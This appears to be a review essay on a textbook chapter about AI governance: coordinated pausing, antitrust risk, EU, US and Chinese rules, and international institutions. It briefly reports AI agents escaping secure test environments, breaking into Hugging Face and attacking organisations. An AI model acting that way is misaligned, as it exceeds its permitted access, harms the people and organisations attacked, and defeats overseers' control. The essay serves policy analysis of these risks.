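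The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, and the chapter doesn't say where in it AI should fall, or whether the limit would apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. What the limit applies to matters because if five companies each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000. There is also no accepted way to show that a model meets any of these limits. For now, a numerical limit would mainly be useful for making companies publish their estimates so that others could challenge them.

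### Internal deployment and Anthropic's threshold

The second version draws on a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues to warn that models in internal deployment may have unusually broad access to company systems and may be used without the formal tests that precede a release. The main risk described in the paper is a feedback loop in which AI automates more AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Rules that start at release would miss this loop. The chapter therefore recommends access controls, approval procedures for internal use, and safeguards against models helping to build their successors.

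Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold, but it has let METR review its reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

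In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

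METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. It is unclear how far any of this applies to messier work.

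METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, an expected speed-up counts as well as an observed one. This is a sensible rule for an early warning, because the estimates are so uncertain that a company could otherwise wait a long time for proof.

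The episode supports both sides of the chapter's argument. Anthropic had the relevant evidence months before the public did, and let outsiders examine it. But in August it chose the more reassuring summary when its private estimate was close to the threshold. Its commercial interests also favor reassurance, because the threshold is supposed to warn of something the company is trying to achieve. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

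### Pausing together

If competition stops companies from slowing down, they could agree to slow down together. The first version describes coordinated pausing, a 2023 proposal for this by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead (2025) sets out its five steps in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and pause similar work. They investigate the ability and put precautions in place. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

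Martinet notes two difficulties: someone has to define a dangerous ability, and agreements between competitors may break antitrust law. US law prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output outright, while for most other agreements they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead's assessment therefore depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions the companies choose:

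| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to have models tested, notify one another and pause | High, because a court may treat it as an agreed limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor says so | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
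| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The question reached a court in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them in California. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

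The case appears to depend on whether those public replies amounted to an agreement. They look closer to voluntary pausing than to a contract, and Felstead notes that courts have rejected the idea that tacit coordination between rivals is enough. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work didn't have to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley had ruled out supporting an exemption.

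Expert support for this kind of cooperation is also weaker than the first version suggests. The first version cites a survey of 92 experts and says that 98% agreed with all of a list of safety practices. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 people were invited and 51 answered. The 98% applies separately to each of seven practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, so the share who agreed with all seven may be lower. The participants were chosen for their expertise in the field, and employees of AI companies were more favourable on average than academics or people from civil society. Coordinated pausing can't work unless developers learn about one another's dangerous models, but "notify other labs" had the lowest average support of the survey's 50 practices and was the only one without a majority,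 with about 42% agreeing.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as OpenAI has done. According to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI was pausing training for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Such pauses leave competitors free to continue. A pause required by law would bind every company it covered and carry no antitrust risk, but a government would have to be willing to impose it.

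## What states and international bodies can do

To bind AI companies by law, a government needs rules that define safe conduct, a way to see what companies are doing, and penalties that companies take seriously. Martinet and colleagues call these safety standards, regulatory visibility and compliance.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Standards turn a law's general words into specific instructions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest general-purpose models. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a web edition of the first version's text, lists what that phrase leaves open, including how much protection is adequate and what evidence would demonstrate it. According to the chapter, nobody can yet reliably measure a model's tendency to deceive or its resistance to misuse. A standard can therefore specify which tests a company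 must run, but it can't set a meaningful pass mark for honesty.

The chapter relies partly on outside scrutiny for visibility. It lists six conditions for this scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access to the model, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence from the developer, resources and expertise. Independence is a problem in current US practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

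Model registries are central databases in which developers describe a model's design, training, test results and likely effects. The AI Safety Atlas suggests they could give early warning of dangerous trends. But developers can register only the abilities they have found, and the chapter describes unexpected abilities as the most worrying.

Incident reports could fill some of that gap. The first version bases its proposal on the American system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near-misses confidentially and without punishment. Martinet credits that system with a steep fall in aviation deaths, although better aircraft and training must explain some of it. For AI, he would make reports of severe harm compulsory and add a confidential channel for near-misses. The AI Act doesn't require companies to report near-misses, because it defines a serious incident by its consequences,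 such as a death or serious damage to property. Among general-purpose models, its reporting duty covers only those with systemic risk, but the chapter implies that it covers all of them.

The chapter's plan would rely on licences for compliance. A developer would need approval before deployment, would face regular audits, and could lose its licence. To get a licence, it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For instance, a developer might claim that releasing its model wouldn't make a biological attack meaningfully more likely. It would break this into smaller claims (the model lacks certain knowledge, safeguards block dangerous requests, thieves can't get the weights) and attach evidence to each, and the regulator would look for the weakest claim.

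A licence required only at deployment is hard to reconcile with the chapter's argument that governments must act earlier. The first version cites a better precedent, which the second omits. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they work with dangerous pathogens. Critics say the program's checklists can miss new risks. Any licensing system also needs skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with new models, and the chapter says that a shortage of experts may be the most serious constraint on AI governance.

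### The European Union

The chapter's appendix presents the AI Act as one broad law that focuses on citizens' rights and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. This describes the rules for uses such as hiring and education fairly well, but frontier models fall mainly under a separate set of rules. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety and public security as well as fundamental rights.

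The chapter gets two dates wrong. It says the EU formally adopted the Act in March 2024, but that was the Parliament's vote, and member states gave final approval in May. It also says drafters completed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in April 2025, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 10 July. April doesn't match the original target or any earlier draft either. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the target as May, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists drafts from November, December and March. The mistake is surprising because CeSIA took part in the drafting.

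Article 99 of the final Act sets a maximum fine of 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, although the chapter says the 7% figure appeared only in earlier drafts. The chapter's 3% maximum is correct for providers of general-purpose models, under Article 101.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, while models already on sale by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Its first big test is how it responds to last summer's incidents, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. So far the Commission has only asked for information, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December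 or be delayed until January.

The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Act does not cover them, Europe's law has the gap around internal use that the chapter's second version warns about.

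### The United States

Martinet and colleagues describe US policy as mostly executive action and chip controls, with few binding rules for AI companies. The US AI Safety Institute "remains active", as they write, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Their description of California's SB 53 as a bill about whistleblowers fits an early draft. The law that the governor signed in September 2025 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

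AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having similar laws, so binding rules do exist at the state level. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

Federal policy still relies on executive action, but its direction has changed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill requiring approval before release as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A practice that depends on the president can end as quickly as the 2023 order did, which is a good reason to want a statute.

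Congress has spent much of the year arguing about whether a federal law should override state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing because of the override. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to leave strong state laws alone and to let the government, not companies, set the standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked bill proposed by Anthropic could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

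The three main proposals of December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
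| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government standards, applied before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the regime in the chapter, and in some ways goes beyond it. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for harm that their models do to third parties without anyone intending it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican backs the draft, and none of the three proposals is law.

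### China

China has regulated AI one application at a time, first recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes and chatbots. The chapter describes social control as the main purpose, citing Article 5 of the 2023 rules on generative AI as an instruction to providers to produce "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content. In the official text, Article 5 states what the government encourages. Providers' duties are in Article 4, which requires them to uphold "core socialist values" but also to prevent discrimination and protect privacy and intellectual property. Censorship is a large part of Chinese AI law, but the chapter overstates the contrast with Europe. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that their developers don't offer to the public in China, much as the EU exempts research.

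The chapter predicts that these rules will lead to a single AI law, because a 2023 legislative plan proposed one. China still had no such law in November 2026. That month, its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

### Why national rules are not enough

According to the chapter, national rules fall short for three reasons. No country controls all AI development, so a dangerous system could come from wherever the rules are loosest. Its harms could cross borders. And governments that fear losing the AI race have a reason to weaken their own rules. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that every country must take part in an agreement. If decisions about frontier AI are as concentrated as the chapter says, a deal between the United States and China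 would cover much of the problem.

A large market can also spread its rules without a treaty, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the rules. The idea fits frontier AI in one respect, because a company trains a model once, and the results of tests it runs for Europe also apply to the same model elsewhere. But a company can also keep its models out of the EU, as Meta said in July 2024 it would do with its next multimodal models because of regulatory uncertainty. The chapter's list of limitations includes the opposite of the Brussels effect, that companies may sell safer systems in regulated markets and riskier ones elsewhere, but the chapter doesn't reconcile the two.

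### Seven jobs for international institutions

The chapter takes its list of institutional functions from a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. The table adds the nearest existing arrangement for each function.

| Function | Model in the chapter | Nearest arrangement today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report; a UN scientific panel created in 2025 |
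| Political consensus and norms | UN climate convention | AI summits |
| Coordination of regulation | None named | OECD principles |
| Enforcement | Jurisdictional certification (first version only) | None |
| Emergency response | Incident centre of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A US-China channel for AI incidents |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Joint testing by national AI institutes |
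| Sharing benefits | A global fund for AI development | None on that scale |

States have made the most progress on functions that barely limit their freedom of action. The chapter mostly leaves out the limits of its institutional models. CERN, for example, lets countries pool money for physics but doesn't stop anyone from doing physics elsewhere, so a similar AI laboratory would not by itself slow a race.

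### The nuclear comparison

Both versions draw lessons from nuclear arms control, following a 2019 paper by Maas. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after some 80 years, which the chapter credits to treaties and a strong norm against proliferation. The first version adds that governments considered but never pursued 14 to 22 weapons programmes, and abandoned another seven after starting them. Scientists helped by advising negotiators and keeping informal contacts open during the Cold War. Norms and expert networks could plausibly help with AI too, although many AI experts work for the companies that a treaty would restrict.

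Inspection carries over to AI much less well. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and account for, whereas a trained model is easy to copy and hide. Large chip clusters are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but they also run ordinary business software, and a state gives up far more by limiting them than by forgoing a bomb. Establishing inspections can also be slow. According to the chapter's first version, the IAEA gained meaningful inspection powers more than two decades after nuclear weapons were first used.

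The chapter also draws a warning from the history of nuclear forces, which have had several near-disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI systems may fail too quickly for a person to step in, so a treaty that relies on human control would also need automatic safeguards.

### Three ways to restrain AI together

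The second version stops at the list of functions. The first also assesses three more specific strategies.

**Non-proliferation** would keep advanced models and chips from states, companies or groups that can't handle them safely, through export controls, better protection against theft, and shared reports on large uses of cloud computing. The main objection is that it may speed up rivals' progress. After the US restricted satellite exports in the 1990s, the US share of the satellite market fell from 73% to 25% in a decade, while China built up its own industry. The reply is that delay still gives safety researchers time. The comparison is also imperfect, because satellite buyers could turn to European suppliers, while ASML has no rival in the most advanced chipmaking machines.

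**Jurisdictional certification**, a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international body certify countries instead of companies. A certified country would license its developers and have a competent regulator. To stay certified, it would also have to ban by law the import of products containing AI from uncertified countries and the sale of chips to those countries. In aviation, a UN agency similarly audits each country's oversight, and the US can bar airlines from countries that fall short.

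A country must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but inspectors could pass its secrets to rivals. Trager and colleagues propose that each country monitor its own companies. This protects secrets, but other states must then decide whether they can trust that country's regulator. Trade bans would also be least effective against the United States and China, which matter most and can retaliate.

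**The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)** is the most drastic of the three. Under this 2023 plan by Jason Hausenloy and colleagues, one international facility would train all models above a compute threshold. Member states would require cloud companies to block training runs above that threshold anywhere else. The facility would work on safe designs and share the benefits. Martinet doubts that leading states would give up their own programmes, and notes that the facility would concentrate enormous power. Like other compute thresholds, MAGIC's would also become outdated as algorithms improve.

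In reply, Martinet cites the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, under which a UN authority would have controlled all fissionable material. The plan became the basis of official US policy, which shows that a leading power can propose international control. But the Soviet Union rejected the version the US put forward, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until controls were working. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A country leading in AI would face the same question of who gives up what first.

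### What exists in December 2026

According to the first version, states are likely to accept international rules when they see extreme risks and can verify compliance without giving away secrets. Governments have made more progress on recognizing the risks than on verifying compliance this way.

The AI safety institutes test models, do research and share what they learn. Ten countries and the EU agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of them, which first met that November. The chapter counts at least 12 national institutes in 2025, but its list includes Australia, which announced its institute only in November 2025. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has no power to block a model. Among the bodies the chapter describes, only the EU's AI Office has both this kind of expertise and the power to impose fines.

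The chapter also says that the AI summits happen twice a year, but they took place in November 2023, May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026, so the gap between them has grown to a year. According to CSIS, international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

The talks between the US and China may matter more. After the September 2026 summit, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and the channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part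 in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this.
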